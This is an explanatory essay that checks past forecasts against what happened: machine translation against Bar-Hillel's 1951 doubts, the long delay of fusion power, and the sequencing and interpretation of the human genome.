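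The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which compares systems every year, now uses whole documents as its standard test. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, evaluated 60 systems. For most languages, human judges marked the errors in each passage and then scored it from 0 to 100. The organisers grouped the entries into statistically distinct clusters by score. Professional translations were in the top cluster for only six of the 15 language pairs that had them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system overall, matched or beat the human translators in ten of those pairs.

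| From English into | Human translation | Best system | Rank of the human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 1 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 1 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 1 |
| Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | 5–8 |
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 9–11 |
| Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | 11–13 |

(Different people judged each language, so scores are comparable only within a row.)

Since Bar-Hillel's standard was the average qualified translator, this is a fairly direct test of his claim, and the machines passed in most of the languages. The organisers had even picked harder documents where they had enough to choose from. But the human translations may not have had the editing that a published book or a sworn legal translation gets, and the judging was rough. Among English-to-Chinese judges, for instance, scores had a correlation of only 0.23. A researcher who rechecked 40 documents in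 Serbian found that the official judges had failed to flag some made-up words and had marked some correct passages as wrong, though Gemini still came out ahead of the human translator.

Kocmi and colleagues found that speech was the hardest material, probably because the systems worked from automatic transcripts that contained mistakes. Literary texts got the highest scores, but this does not show that machines have mastered literature. The English text was part of an amateur story posted online, and the organisers had too few stories to select for difficulty. Judges who mark errors may also give a high score to a translation that is correct but loses the author's voice. Systems still had trouble with non-standard input, specialised vocabulary and grammatical gender.

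The results for Maasai, a language of East Africa, were far worse. The best system scored 9.8 out of 100, and systems often produced Swahili, which belongs to a different language family. Kocmi and colleagues call the output largely unusable. But the human translation scored only 9.6, and the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.17, so we can't tell from this test how far the machines were behind people.

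Translation of other small languages has improved quickly since then. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by a team at the Chinese company Tencent, tests models on 64 languages with relatively little text to learn from. For translation to and from English, the team's previous model, also from 2026, scored 68 out of 100 and its new model scored 93. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95, the same as it did on a separate set of 33 languages.

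However, AI models did the scoring, and they seem less reliable for small languages. The Tencent team used two scoring methods, whose results for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol differed by about three points on translation between English and the 33 languages, but by 20 points (92 against 72) on translation between Mandarin and a group of five languages that includes Tibetan and Uyghur. The team also left Ligurian, Ladin and Northern Sami out of its results on the 2026 WMT test.

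The older tests are becoming too easy. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report by the AI company Cohere, describes a WMT test from 2024 as mostly solved by the top systems and the 2026 test as significantly harder. In its call for a competition on technical terms, WMT (2026) describes general translation as nearly human in widely used languages, but the translation of scientific, technical and legal texts as far from solved. Bar-Hillel expected this sort of difficulty in 1951, when he pointed out that 10,000 well-chosen words would cover more than 90% of an average text, but that the remaining rare words carry the most information.

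The partnership of machine and human editor that Bar-Hillel favored has also done well. According to WMT (2026), the reference translations in the 2026 test are machine output that people edited or that software selected and reviewed. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked the entries with an automatic evaluator. Machine output edited by people came first, with an average rank of 1.3, while translations that people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. Human judges might rank them differently.

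### A modern pen

Bar-Hillel was sure that anyone who saw the details of one Georgetown program could, within a week, find a sentence that defeated it. In 2026 some 260 people tried something similar with current systems. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 examples that most leading systems get wrong and a competent person can get right. One is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The usual Czech word for nurse, *sestra*, is feminine, but a reader knows that the holders of a men's record are men. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the feminine word.

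This is a better test than the original sentence about the pen, which so many authors have discussed that a model could have learned the answer from them. The best model passed about 40% of the examples in the benchmark's evaluation set, while the human translations passed at least 90%. These figures are weak evidence about ordinary text, because an example qualified only if nearly all the systems shown to the contributor failed it. Contributors needed about ten attempts to find each example, whereas in 1960 Bar-Hillel could give a single six-word sentence that no existing program could translate correctly.

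When Zouhar and colleagues told the models what to watch for, the average pass rate rose from 7% to 90%. Part of that rise is unsurprising because some of the hints gave away the answer. But when the models wrote their own hints first, the pass rate was only 13%. It seems that the models can usually produce the right translation but often fail to identify that a particular fact matters. Bar-Hillel had asked how a machine would make an inference in the situations where a person would, so his objection about inference still partly holds.

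His warning about mistakes in fluent translations still holds too. When the Tencent team checked 5,000 everyday translations by its previous model, 56% contained at least one accuracy problem and 21% omitted or added something. *Hy-MT3* notes that fluency rarely reveals such errors. The new model cut the share of translations with mistranslations by 43%.

### The two verdicts

Bar-Hillel's forecast was clearly better than Dostert's on timing. Dostert's five years ended in 1959, when no machine could do what he had forecast. Bar-Hillel's "foreseeable future" has no end date, but no machine came close to his standard for about half a century, and the first serious claim of parity came 58 years after he wrote. He was wrong in his stronger claim that fully automatic high-quality translation could never be attained. By 2025 a machine had met his standard in ten of the language pairs that WMT tested.

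Bar-Hillel was right that good translation depends on knowledge of the world, and the mistake about the nurses is just the kind he described. But he wrongly assumed that a machine could get this knowledge only if people wrote it down or worked out a scheme of inference. Machines could learn much of what they needed from the encyclopedia by training on text instead, without anyone having to write it. Weaver, who set no date, was also partly right, because context is often enough for a machine that has already learned from a great deal of other text.

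Bar-Hillel could have made a better forecast from his own remarks. He had written that good translation would need machines that learn, and that such machines barely existed. He could have concluded from this that good translation would not come until machines could learn from very large amounts of text. That forecast would have been right about both the delay and how it ended.

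## Why has fusion power taken so long?

Unlike machine translation, which arrived late, fusion power has still not arrived, although physicists have been forecasting it since the 1950s. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as happens in the sun and in a hydrogen bomb. A power station would have to do this in a controlled way, and nobody has yet built a machine that generates more electricity from fusion than it uses.

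### What a reactor must achieve

Nuclei carry positive charge and repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide at great speed, which requires very hot fuel. The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and even that needs about 100 million °C. At such temperatures electrons break away from their atoms and the fuel becomes a plasma, a gas of charged particles. Contact with a solid wall would cool the plasma, so most designs hold it in a magnetic field. Others crush a pellet of fuel so quickly that some of it fuses before it flies apart.

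A hot plasma constantly loses heat, and a reactor has to replace it. Let *n* be the number of nuclei per cubic metre and *T* the temperature in kiloelectronvolts (1 keV is about 11.6 million °C). Let *τ* be the energy confinement time, roughly how long the plasma would stay hot if nothing heated it. Each cubic metre holds 3*nT* of heat, so it loses 3*nT*/*τ* per second. Fusion releases *n*²⟨*σv*⟩*E*/4 per second, where *E* is the energy from one reaction (17,600 keV) and ⟨*σv*⟩ expresses how readily nuclei fuse at that temperature. A fifth of this energy stays in the plasma, and neutrons carry off the rest. If *Q* is the fusion power divided by the heating power supplied from outside, gains and losses balance when

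*nTτ* = 12*T*² / [⟨*σv*⟩*E*(1/5 + 1/*Q*)]

The left side is the triple product, the usual measure of progress in fusion. At 15 keV the formula gives roughly 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> keV·s/m³ for breakeven (*Q* = 1) and 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> for ignition, when the plasma keeps itself hot. Real plasmas also radiate heat and contain impurities, and Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, put breakeven for magnetic machines near 10<sup>21</sup>. They warn that density and confinement time can make up for each other but not for a low temperature. MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, passed 10<sup>21</sup>, but at 2.6 keV it was too cold for breakeven.

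The scientific gain, *Q*, excludes the electricity that runs the equipment. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California fired 2 megajoules of laser light at a pellet and got about 3 megajoules of fusion energy from it. According to EnergyNow (2023), the lasers needed about 300 megajoules to fire that pulse. Whole-plant gain counts all of that energy and the losses in turning heat into electricity. A commercial plant must also sell its electricity at a price people will pay.

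### Why physicists expected it soon

In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha opened a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva. He predicted that someone would find a method for "liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner within the next two decades" (reprinted in IAEA, 2008). Some American power companies feared that their planned uranium plants would be obsolete before they were finished, according to a magazine report from that July (quoted in IAEA, 2008).

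The optimism had a basis, since physicists built a nuclear reactor four years after the discovery of fission and a hydrogen bomb after less than three years of development. In 1951 the Princeton astrophysicist Lyman Spitzer proposed a similar pace for fusion. *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024), a history from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes his plan. A small Model A would heat a plasma to a million degrees to test whether a magnetic field could hold it. Next would come a larger Model B, then a Model C at 100 million degrees, in effect a prototype power station. Spitzer expected to know within four years whether controlled fusion was possible and, if it was, to have Model C running within a decade.

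Fission turned out to be a poor precedent for fusion. The physicist Edward Teller, who had worked on the hydrogen bomb, explained why in *Peaceful Uses of Fusion* (1958), a paper for the second Geneva conference. Operators can control a fission chain reaction by absorbing some of its neutrons, but fusion depends on temperature. Once the fuel is hot enough, the reaction heats it further and speeds up, so a slow release of energy is possible only in a very thin gas, which then has to be kept in place.

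### What the plans left out

Spitzer had treated the plasma as a collection of independent particles. A charged particle in a magnetic field spirals along a field line. Bending the tube into a ring makes the field stronger on the inside of the bend, so the particle slowly drifts towards the wall. Spitzer's machine, the stellarator, twisted the ring into a figure eight so that the drifts cancelled out.

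This works for a single particle in a fixed field. But the particles in a plasma also carry currents, and those currents change the field that holds them. Teller described how to test whether such an arrangement is stable. One imagines moving a bit of the plasma slightly and calculates whether the move lowers the total energy. If it does, the disturbance grows. The earliest designs for the stellarator and for a rival machine called the pinch failed this test.

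Model A reached about half its expected temperature, and its plasma escaped far sooner than Spitzer had calculated. Model B reached a million degrees but leaked just as badly. Atoms knocked off the walls also cooled the plasma by radiating heat away. By 1958 stellarators had passed 0.1 keV, but fusing deuterium and tritium required a few keV. A stellarator could hold its plasma for about a millisecond, but a reactor needed to hold it for about a second. Physicists also found that hotter plasma escaped faster, and in the mid-1960s they still did not know whether any machine could hold it long enough to be useful.

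### A false dawn

Measuring a plasma was nearly as hard as confining one. The British pinch machine ZETA drove a current through a ring of gas, and the current's magnetic field squeezed the gas. ZETA gave off neutrons, as fusing deuterium does. Early in 1958 John Cockcroft, who directed the laboratory at Harwell, told reporters he was "90 per cent certain" that the neutrons came from controlled fusion. British newspapers announced that the country had made its own sun. The laboratory withdrew the claim within months, because the neutrons had come from a few stray particles that reached fusion speeds while most of the plasma was much cooler.

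By September Cockcroft was more careful. He told the Geneva conference that he agreed with his colleague Peter Thonemann, who thought that reaching breakeven might well take ten years, and that it would take at least another ten to learn whether a fusion power station could pay. Bhabha kept to his original date of 1975. Time's *Science* (1958) reported that a few scientists at the conference were even more optimistic.

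Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet programme, refused to give a date for fusion power. At a conference in Salzburg in 1961, he compared physicists' early hopes to a sinner's hope of reaching Paradise without going through Purgatory. He thought they would eventually solve the problem, but that nobody knew how long it would take. His forecast can't be scored for timing, but it reflected the state of knowledge better than any forecast that gave a date.

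### Progress without a theory

Soviet physicists had been working on a different machine, the tokamak, which holds plasma in a ring with external magnets and a current through the plasma. Most researchers elsewhere thought it too cumbersome to make a good power station. In 1968 the Soviet team announced temperatures of 10 million degrees and confinement times of up to 20 milliseconds. Princeton's Model C had reached only a million degrees and one millisecond. After ZETA, many people suspected another measuring error, so the Soviets invited British physicists to bring a new laser thermometer to Moscow. The visitors confirmed the result in 1969, and by 1972 other countries had 17 tokamaks under construction.

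No one knew why tokamaks worked so well. Researchers built many of them and fitted scaling laws, formulas that relate performance to size, shape and magnetic field without explaining the cause. For example, doubling the radius might quadruple the confinement time, because a particle that wanders at random takes about four times as long to travel twice as far.

*Two Historic Fusion Documents Published* (2001) recounts that a 1974 US government report defended this approach as reasonable but warned that nobody could be sure of extrapolating "over large factors" without knowing the physics. The warning was sound. Three large tokamaks started up between 1982 and 1985: TFTR at Princeton, the Joint European Torus (JET) in England and JT-60 in Japan. Their builders wanted breakeven or its equivalent in ordinary deuterium, but none of the machines reached it in the 1980s. Some of the biggest improvements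 came by luck. West German researchers found a better way of running a tokamak in 1982, and the TFTR team doubled its confinement time in 1986 after cleaning the vessel unusually well. JET set the tokamak record for scientific gain in 1997, at about two thirds.

The growth of the triple product was a poor reason to expect a fusion power station soon. Supporters of fusion often point out that the triple product has grown as fast as computing power, and the IAEA gives a doubling time of 1.8 years. IFP replies that this is slow for a technology that barely works, because doubling the performance of a useless machine usually leaves it useless. Fission power grew much faster, from half a watt in the first reactor in 1942 to ten million watts in a submarine reactor twelve years later.

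### Teller's forecast

Teller thought it would take "several more years" to build a machine that produced more electricity than it consumed. After that, he wrote, the practical difficulties "may be even greater than those with which we are struggling right now". Radiation would keep people away from the machine, so operators would have to do all maintenance by remote control. Neutrons would change the properties of its materials, and radiation from the plasma would heat its inner surfaces intensely. He concluded that fusion energy would probably be too costly to exploit economically before the end of the 20th century.

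At Geneva he said that fusion could be done, but that he did not expect it to be of practical importance in that century. He added that this might be much too conservative and that the next decade might prove him wrong. He compared fusion research to the study of flight a hundred years earlier, and expected surprises. Fifty years later, the foreword to the IAEA's booklet reversed his forecast, saying he had predicted that people would be able to exploit fusion energy before 2000.

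The same paper contains a less successful forecast. Teller thought it reasonable to expect that engineers would generate electricity from underground hydrogen bomb explosions before they did so with controlled fusion. Nobody has built such a power station, so he was too optimistic about that approach, despite his caution about controlled fusion.

Ten years later, the optimists had moved their dates back. In February 1968 David Rose, an MIT engineer, said that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the grid 20 to 30 years after that, between 1993 and 2003. Temming's *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy* reprints the forecast. Rose came much closer to Teller's date than Bhabha had, but no fusion plant supplied the grid by 2003.

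### Lidsky's forecast

Lawrence Lidsky, Rose's former student at MIT, had worked on fusion for about twenty years when he published "The Trouble with Fusion" in 1983. He accepted that physicists might well get deuterium and tritium to burn, but he objected to the power station that would follow: "Even if the fusion program produces a reactor, no one will want it."

Most of Lidsky's argument follows from the neutrons that fusion produces. They carry 80% of the energy, and because they have no charge, magnetic fields cannot confine them. They strike the surrounding structure, damage it and make it radioactive. A reactor therefore needs a thick blanket to catch them, then a shield, then magnets. Lidsky estimated that the plasma and these layers would have a total radius of about five metres. He argued that a machine that large and complicated would be expensive and unreliable, and could not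 compete with existing fission reactors.

Stacey, a fusion engineer at Georgia Tech, answered Lidsky point by point in *Commentaries on Criticisms of Magnetic Fusion* (1999). He thought that better ways of running a tokamak had cut its radius to three or four metres. He expected damage to fall off quickly with depth, so that parts more than half a metre behind the wall would last as long as the plant, and he expected new alloys to make the wall itself last longer. He also argued that complex machines can be reliable, as jet airliners are.

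But Stacey conceded that a stainless steel wall would need replacing about once a year. He also projected that fusion electricity in the middle of the 21st century would cost about 50% more than electricity from advanced fission plants and about twice as much as electricity from gas, before any credit for lower emissions or easier waste disposal. Buyers who valued those advantages enough might still pay that price, but the estimate, which came from a defender of fusion, does not refute Lidsky.

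Lidsky's proposed remedy, shifting research to fuels that release few or no neutrons, was weaker than his criticism. Stacey replied that at a given pressure such fuels produce 50 to 100 times less power per unit of volume and need confinement 25 to 50 times better, which would make the unsolved physics much harder.

### Was the money missing?

Many fusion scientists instead blame the delay on a lack of funding. Paz-Soldan, the director of Columbia University's fusion centre, writes in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* that governments funded fusion research at a "sub-critical level" for much of its history. The usual evidence is the *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan*, published in 1976 by ERDA, the US energy research agency. The plan set out five programmes, which it called Logics, and estimated when each would lead to a demonstration power station.

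| Programme | Level of effort | Demonstration plant |
|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Steady research | Perhaps never |
| Logic II | Moderate growth | Early 21st century |
| Logic III | Aggressive | 1998 |
| Logic IV | Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s |
| Logic V | Maximum useful effort | About 1990 |

The total cost would be roughly $15 billion in 1978 dollars. Congress adopted the goal in 1980 with a law that called for a demonstration plant by 2000, but it never provided the money. Stephen Dean, who had chaired the planning committee, noted in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* that President Carter signed the law just as the energy crisis was ending. Spending on magnetic fusion peaked at $468.5 million in 1984. By 1987 it had fallen to about $341 million, according to Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). IFP finds that after the peak, spending fell below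 even the level of Logic I. The government mothballed one large machine the day after workers finished building it. Princeton never got a successor to TFTR that could ignite a plasma, although the plan depended on one.

The optimists have a fair defence, because the government did not meet the condition attached to the 1998 date. But the dates also depended on results. ERDA wrote that Logic III assumed adequate progress, and that a more or less optimistic view of the physics would change the dates substantially.

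Results from the machines that were funded suggest that the dates would have slipped anyway. TFTR, the next big step in the plan, was meant to reach breakeven, but when it set a record for fusion power in 1994, its gain was only about 0.3. The European-funded JET also fell short of breakeven, and the Japanese-funded JT-60 reached equivalent conditions only in the 1990s, after a rebuild. The United States accounted for only about a third of the world's effort in 1976, so American cuts can't explain why nobody else built a power station.

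NIF is the best test of whether a lack of money caused the delays, because its value to nuclear weapons research protected its budget. Its planners expected to finish it in 2002 for $2.1 billion. It opened in 2009 at a cost of about $4 billion, and took another 13 years to achieve ignition. In 2011 a senior official at the Department of Energy said that "some science discovery may be required". Since NIF had the money, most of those 13 years were due to physics that nobody had understood.

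More money would probably have brought fusion closer. It could have paid for a larger tokamak in the 1990s, and physicists would have learned decades earlier how a plasma behaves when fusion provides most of its heat. But researchers would still have needed several machines in sequence, each taking about a decade to design, build and understand. *Fusion power's future* (Turchi, 2022) compares fusion with electric rocket engines, which people also used to joke about and which improved through frequent, quick trials. Fusion experiments are so big and costly that researchers get few attempts. A plan to reach a power station in 22 years left almost no time for any machine to fail.

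### Where fusion stands in 2026

NIF achieved the first scientific gain above 1 on 5 December 2022, at 1.5, and reached 4.13 in April 2025. By May 2026 it had achieved ignition ten times, one of its scientists told Gizmodo in *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?*. Even its record shot released about 3% of the energy its lasers draw. It can fire up to about three times a day, but a power station would need about ten shots a second.

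ITER, an international tokamak in southern France, is supposed to reach a gain of 10. Its first design, from 1997, would have cost $10 billion and been ready in 2008. The partners then chose a smaller machine for $5 billion and expected to switch it on in 2016. The official cost has since risen to $22 billion. In 2024 the project moved the start of research to 2034 and the first use of deuterium and tritium at full scale to 2039. Stacey had offered ITER's design as evidence that engineers could cope with the complexity Lidsky described. The delays and rising costs since then support Lidsky's view, though a project run by more than two dozen countries would probably have been slow with any technology.

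SPARC, a much smaller tokamak in Massachusetts, may reach that goal first. Its builder, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, uses new superconductors that produce stronger magnetic fields, which can hold the same plasma in less space. The company had once hoped to run SPARC in 2025. Trabish (2026) reports in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* that in August 2026 the chief executive said the machine was "about 80% complete". Writing for the company in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, Shankland (2026) says that operation will start "in coming months" and that the design allows for a gain above 10. He also reports that 13 of the main magnets have gone through testing with almost identical results.

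If SPARC works, it will weaken Lidsky's argument about size but not his argument about neutrons, because a smaller machine with the same power sends more neutrons through each square metre of wall. SPARC will not generate electricity. The company plans to do that with a later machine called ARC.

### "Always 30 years away"

People have joked since at least the 1970s that fusion is always 20, 30 or 50 years away. Eduard Hintz, a German physicist who attended the 1958 conference, told the IAEA that such numbers arose because journalists would not accept "we don't know". Scientists said "20 years or more" instead, since nobody could predict what would happen over so long a period. Turchi, after sixty years in the field, remembers the estimates growing rather than staying fixed. The reactor was said to be 10 years away when the research was 10 years old, and 20 years away when it was 20 years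 old.

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, collected 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 and fitted a curve to their estimates of the wait for a first fusion plant. The expected wait was 19.3 years in 1993, 28.3 in 2003, 27.8 in 2013 and 17.8 in 2023. They conclude that the joke that fusion is always decades away is wrong, and that fusion is getting closer. However, adding each wait to its year gives expected dates of 2012, 2031, 2041 and 2041, so the date stopped slipping after 2013 but has not yet moved earlier. The data are also rough, since some of the publications only repeated the joke and Takeda and colleagues counted it as a forecast.

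### The two verdicts

| Forecaster | Forecast | Date given | Timing verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spitzer, 1951 | Prototype power station | About 1961, if plasma could be held | Too early |
| Bhabha, 1955 | Controlled fusion energy | 1975 | Too early |
| Cockcroft, 1958 | Breakeven | About 1968 | Too early by 54 years |
| Teller, 1958 | Net electricity | "Several more years" | Too early |
| Teller, 1958 | Economic power | Not before 2000 | Right |
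| Rose, 1968 | Power on the grid | 1993–2003 | Too early |
| ERDA, 1976 | Demonstration plant | 1998, if funded | Condition not met |
| Lidsky, 1983 | A reactor that buyers want | Never, with deuterium and tritium | Open |

Bhabha was clearly predicting a useful power source, since he said in the same speech that the discovery would solve the world's energy problem forever. Laboratories had produced small amounts of controlled fusion by 1975, but that fulfils his prediction only on a generous reading.

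The obstacle to scientific gain was the behaviour of plasma. Spitzer's plan left it out, and he was wrong about both the date and the difficulty. By 1958 Cockcroft and Teller had both correctly identified plasma instabilities as the problem, but they underestimated it, expecting physicists to overcome it in about a decade. Lasers eventually provided a route to gain without magnetic confinement, but laser fusion had instabilities of its own and took about sixty years.

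No fusion machine has produced more energy than its whole plant consumes, so every forecast that one would do so by a date now past was wrong, including Teller's. Difficult plasma physics and a shortage of money both held fusion back, and the record of the machines that were funded suggests that physics mattered more.

Teller predicted the timing of economic fusion power better than Bhabha or Rose, but he was less accurate about the reasons for the delay. He expected a working machine fairly soon, followed by decades in which neutron damage, remote maintenance and cost would keep it off the market. His timing was right largely because the plasma problem lasted longer than he expected, so that by 2000 those later difficulties had not yet had a chance to delay anything.

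His reasons and Lidsky's seem to hold up better for the period since then. When Gizmodo asked fusion researchers in 2026 what stood in the way, one named materials that can survive the radiation, and another the task of making every part of a plant work together. A third blamed decades of inadequate funding. No one has built a fusion power plant yet, so it is too early to tell whether Lidsky was right that nobody will want one. That will depend on what the first plants cost to build and how often they break down.

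## Was the human genome harder to read or to use?

Genome researchers, unlike fusion researchers, reached their main technical target ahead of schedule. The human genome is the full set of DNA in a human cell, about three billion chemical units called bases. Genes are the stretches of DNA that cells use as instructions, mostly for making proteins. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its supporters hoped that scientists would read the sequence of bases and explain how differences in it produce traits and diseases, and that doctors would use those explanations to cure people. Many forecasts combined these three goals, but progress on each should be judged separately.

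### Reading three billion bases

Scientists first seriously discussed sequencing the human genome in 1985. Collins, Morgan and Patrinos recall in *The Human Genome Project* (2003) that many biologists thought the idea crazy or at best premature. The best-equipped laboratories could then read about 1,000 bases a day, so one of them would have needed more than 8,000 years to read the genome once. The geneticist Sidney Kushner pointed out in an early letter to *The Scientist* that nobody had yet sequenced even the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which has about four million bases. According to *Notes from a Revolution*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, other opponents argued that the technology did not exist, that the project would take money from smaller studies and that most of the information would be useless.

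In 1988 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended a 15-year project costing about $200 million a year. Congress heard that it would cost $3 billion in 1991 dollars and end by late 2005. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which led the American side, announced its completion in April 2003. NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) gives the cost as $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars.

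The saving is a little less impressive than it sounds. The U.S. Department of Energy's yearly figures put American spending at about $3.7 billion in total between 1990 and 2003, before adjusting for inflation. American taxpayers also didn't have to fund the whole sequence, since NHGRI (1998) expected 30 to 40% of it to come from Britain's Wellcome Trust and other foreign partners. Even so, the project did far better than the fusion machines, whose costs often doubled.

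Whether the Human Genome Project finished early depends on what counts as finished. The 2003 sequence covered about 99% of the regions that contain genes, with fewer than 400 gaps. It left out long repetitive stretches, where the pieces look too alike for a computer to put them together correctly. Another group of scientists filled in these stretches, about 8% of the genome, only in 2022. The missing parts contain few genes, and the planners had warned in 1998 that they might not finish them, so it would be harsh to call the project 17 years late, even though the original goal was the "complete sequence".

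### How the pace picked up

Sequencing machines of the 1990s could read only 500 to 800 bases at a time, so laboratories broke the DNA into overlapping fragments, read each one, and pieced the results together by computer. In late 1997 JASON (1997), a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, calculated that the project needed to average 400 million bases a year to finish on time, when worldwide capacity was about 100 million. JASON wrote that most observers thought meeting the deadline would require significant advances in technology. It found no new method ready for use on that scale and advised the project to keep improving the existing one.

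The laboratories did so with better enzymes and dyes, more automation, and machines that ran the DNA through fine tubes instead of slabs of gel. In February 1999, with less than 15% of the genome sequenced, Francis Collins, the director of NHGRI, proposed to have a rough draft of 90% by the following spring. *Contemplating the End of the Beginning* (Collins, 2001) gives the calculation. The five largest centres might manage 36 million reads a year, each of 500 bases, and about 75% would succeed. That would yield 13.5 billion bases, enough to cover the genome four and a half times, which was within the four- to five-fold coverage a draft needed.

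The plan was risky because attempts to increase production more than two- or threefold in a year had nearly always failed. The new machines worked badly for months, and by September 1999 the centres were well behind. But by January 2000 they were together sequencing 1,000 bases a second, and they announced the draft that June.

The early opponents were right that the technology to sequence the human genome did not exist in the 1980s. But the planners knew this too, and their 15-year estimate allowed for it. They spent the first years on maps, better machines and the smaller genomes of other species.

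### Was it 1% complete at the halfway point?

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil often cites the Human Genome Project as evidence that sceptics do not understand exponential growth. As Kurzweil (2007) tells it, the sceptics were still "going strong" seven and a half years into the 15-year project, when only 1% was done. But he says that 1% doubled seven times is more than 100%, "and that is exactly what happened".

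The midpoint of the 15 years was the spring of 1998. Readers can check the figure against reports from the time, including those by JASON and NHGRI, Walgate's *Public or private?*, written on the day of the draft announcement, and Maher's *A Flood in Genomics*, from late 2001.

| Date | Finished sequence | Including rough draft |
|---|---|---|
| November 1997 | 2.7% | – |
| October 1998 | About 6% | – |
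| Early 1999 | Close to 10% | Under 15% |
| June 2000 | 24% | 87% |
| Late 2001 | 55% | 97% |
| April 2003 | 99% of gene-containing regions | – |

(JASON's figure for 1997 counts all continuous stretches of at least 10,000 bases.)

The project was therefore about 3 to 6% complete at the halfway point. Seven annual doublings from 1998 would also have ended in 2005, not 2003. Kurzweil elsewhere put the project at 2% after ten years, when the draft covered about 90% of the genome.

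He was more accurate about the rate. Going from 2.7% to 99% takes about 5.2 doublings, and the project did it in about 65 months, or one doubling every twelve and a half months. But the growth was uneven. The total including the draft rose about sixfold in the 16 months after Collins made his proposal, while the last two doublings of finished sequence took almost three years. A fivefold rise in yearly American spending between 1990 and 2003 also contributed to the growth.

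Kurzweil doesn't name the sceptics of 1998, and the people running the project were not among them. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Passes Midpoint* (1998) reported that researchers expected to finish on time and within budget. That October, with only 6% done, the planners moved the deadline two years earlier. Early progress can indeed look tiny on a successful project, but engineers who tracked their own costs and output already knew this.

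### From $95 million to $525

Sequencing became much cheaper after the project ended. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which republishes NHGRI's official figures, puts the cost of one human genome at about $95 million in September 2001. The cost had fallen to $525 by May 2022, when the series ends. If it had halved every two years, roughly as computing power has doubled, it would have been about $74,000.

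The fall in cost sped up in January 2008, when the centres switched to machines that read huge numbers of short fragments at once. NHGRI's figures since then are also based on having a finished human genome as a guide, which makes each new one easier to piece together than the first. The figures include labour, chemicals and machines but leave out most of the analysis, including any attempt to work out what the sequence means, so they cover only the first of the three targets.

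### Lewontin's case against the "grail"

Richard Lewontin, a Harvard geneticist, thought the Human Genome Project would succeed in reading the genome but that its promoters were wrong about what would follow. In "The Dream of the Human Genome," published in The New York Review of Books in 1992, he wrote that the promoters expected to find the defective genes, deduce from the sequence how each one caused disease, and then design a treatment. He argued that the second step would usually fail.

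One of his reasons was that the meaning of a piece of DNA depends on its context. The sequence GTAAGT sometimes codes for two particular amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and sometimes marks where the cell should cut the genetic message. Elsewhere it may be only a spacer. Nobody knew what determined its role in each case. JASON made much the same point five years later, comparing genetics to an opera in a language the audience does not understand.

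Lewontin also argued that genes do not determine how an organism turns out, even when everyone can read them. A fruit fly has different numbers of sensory hairs on its left and right sides, although both sides have the same genes and developed in the same conditions. Chance events inside the developing fly cause the difference.

Lewontin's most practical objection was that there is no single human genome. Any two people differ at about three million bases, so comparing one sick person with one healthy person shows almost nothing. Researchers would need to compare many of each, and even that might fail. Across people with haemophilia, whose blood does not clot properly, there were 208 different changes in a single gene. If most diseases were like that, Lewontin wrote, people with the same disease would have no genetic difference in common.

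Some of Lewontin's argument was already wrong in 1992. He claimed that the evidence for a genetic predisposition to diabetes was no better than in 1952, but researchers had linked type 1 diabetes to genes of the immune system in the 1970s. Geneticists have since found hundreds of regions of the genome that affect the risk of type 2 diabetes, using the kind of comparison he had asked for. Called a genome-wide association study, it checks hundreds of thousands of positions in the DNA of many people with and without a disease. Common differences did exist, but each had a surprisingly small effect.

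### Fewer genes than expected

Biologists had also misjudged the number of genes. The project's founding goal mentioned "more than 50,000", some of its advisers assumed 100,000, and as late as April 2000 The Washington Times (2000) gave an estimate of 80,000 to 100,000. The current count of protein-coding genes is just under 20,000. Geneticists ran a betting pool on the number from 2000 to 2003, and the winning guess, 25,947, was the lowest entered but still thousands too high.

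The complexity of the human genome was in how cells use the genes. Each gene can yield several proteins, and stretches of DNA outside the genes control when and where cells switch them on. A critic who expected hidden complexity might have wrongly predicted more genes than supporters of the genome project did.

### The missing heritability of height

Height shows the problem of explanation most clearly, because it is easy to measure and runs strongly in families. Genetic differences account for about 80% of the variation in height within the populations studied, a share known as heritability. When Manolio and colleagues (2009) reviewed the evidence in *Finding the missing heritability of complex diseases*, researchers had found about 40 places in the genome that affect height, which together explained about 5% of the variation. Geneticists called the gap the missing heritability.

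A calculation shows how so much could be missing. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the copies of some gene in a population carry a version that adds *a* centimetres, and that the standard deviation of height is *σ*. The share of the variation it explains is

2*p*(1 − *p*)*a*² / *σ*²

With *p* = 0.5, *a* = 0.4 cm and *σ* = 6.5 cm, this is about 0.19%. An effect of 0.4 cm is large for a common variant, yet it would take over 400 such variants to account for 80% of the variation. If each added only 0.1 cm, it would take almost 7,000.

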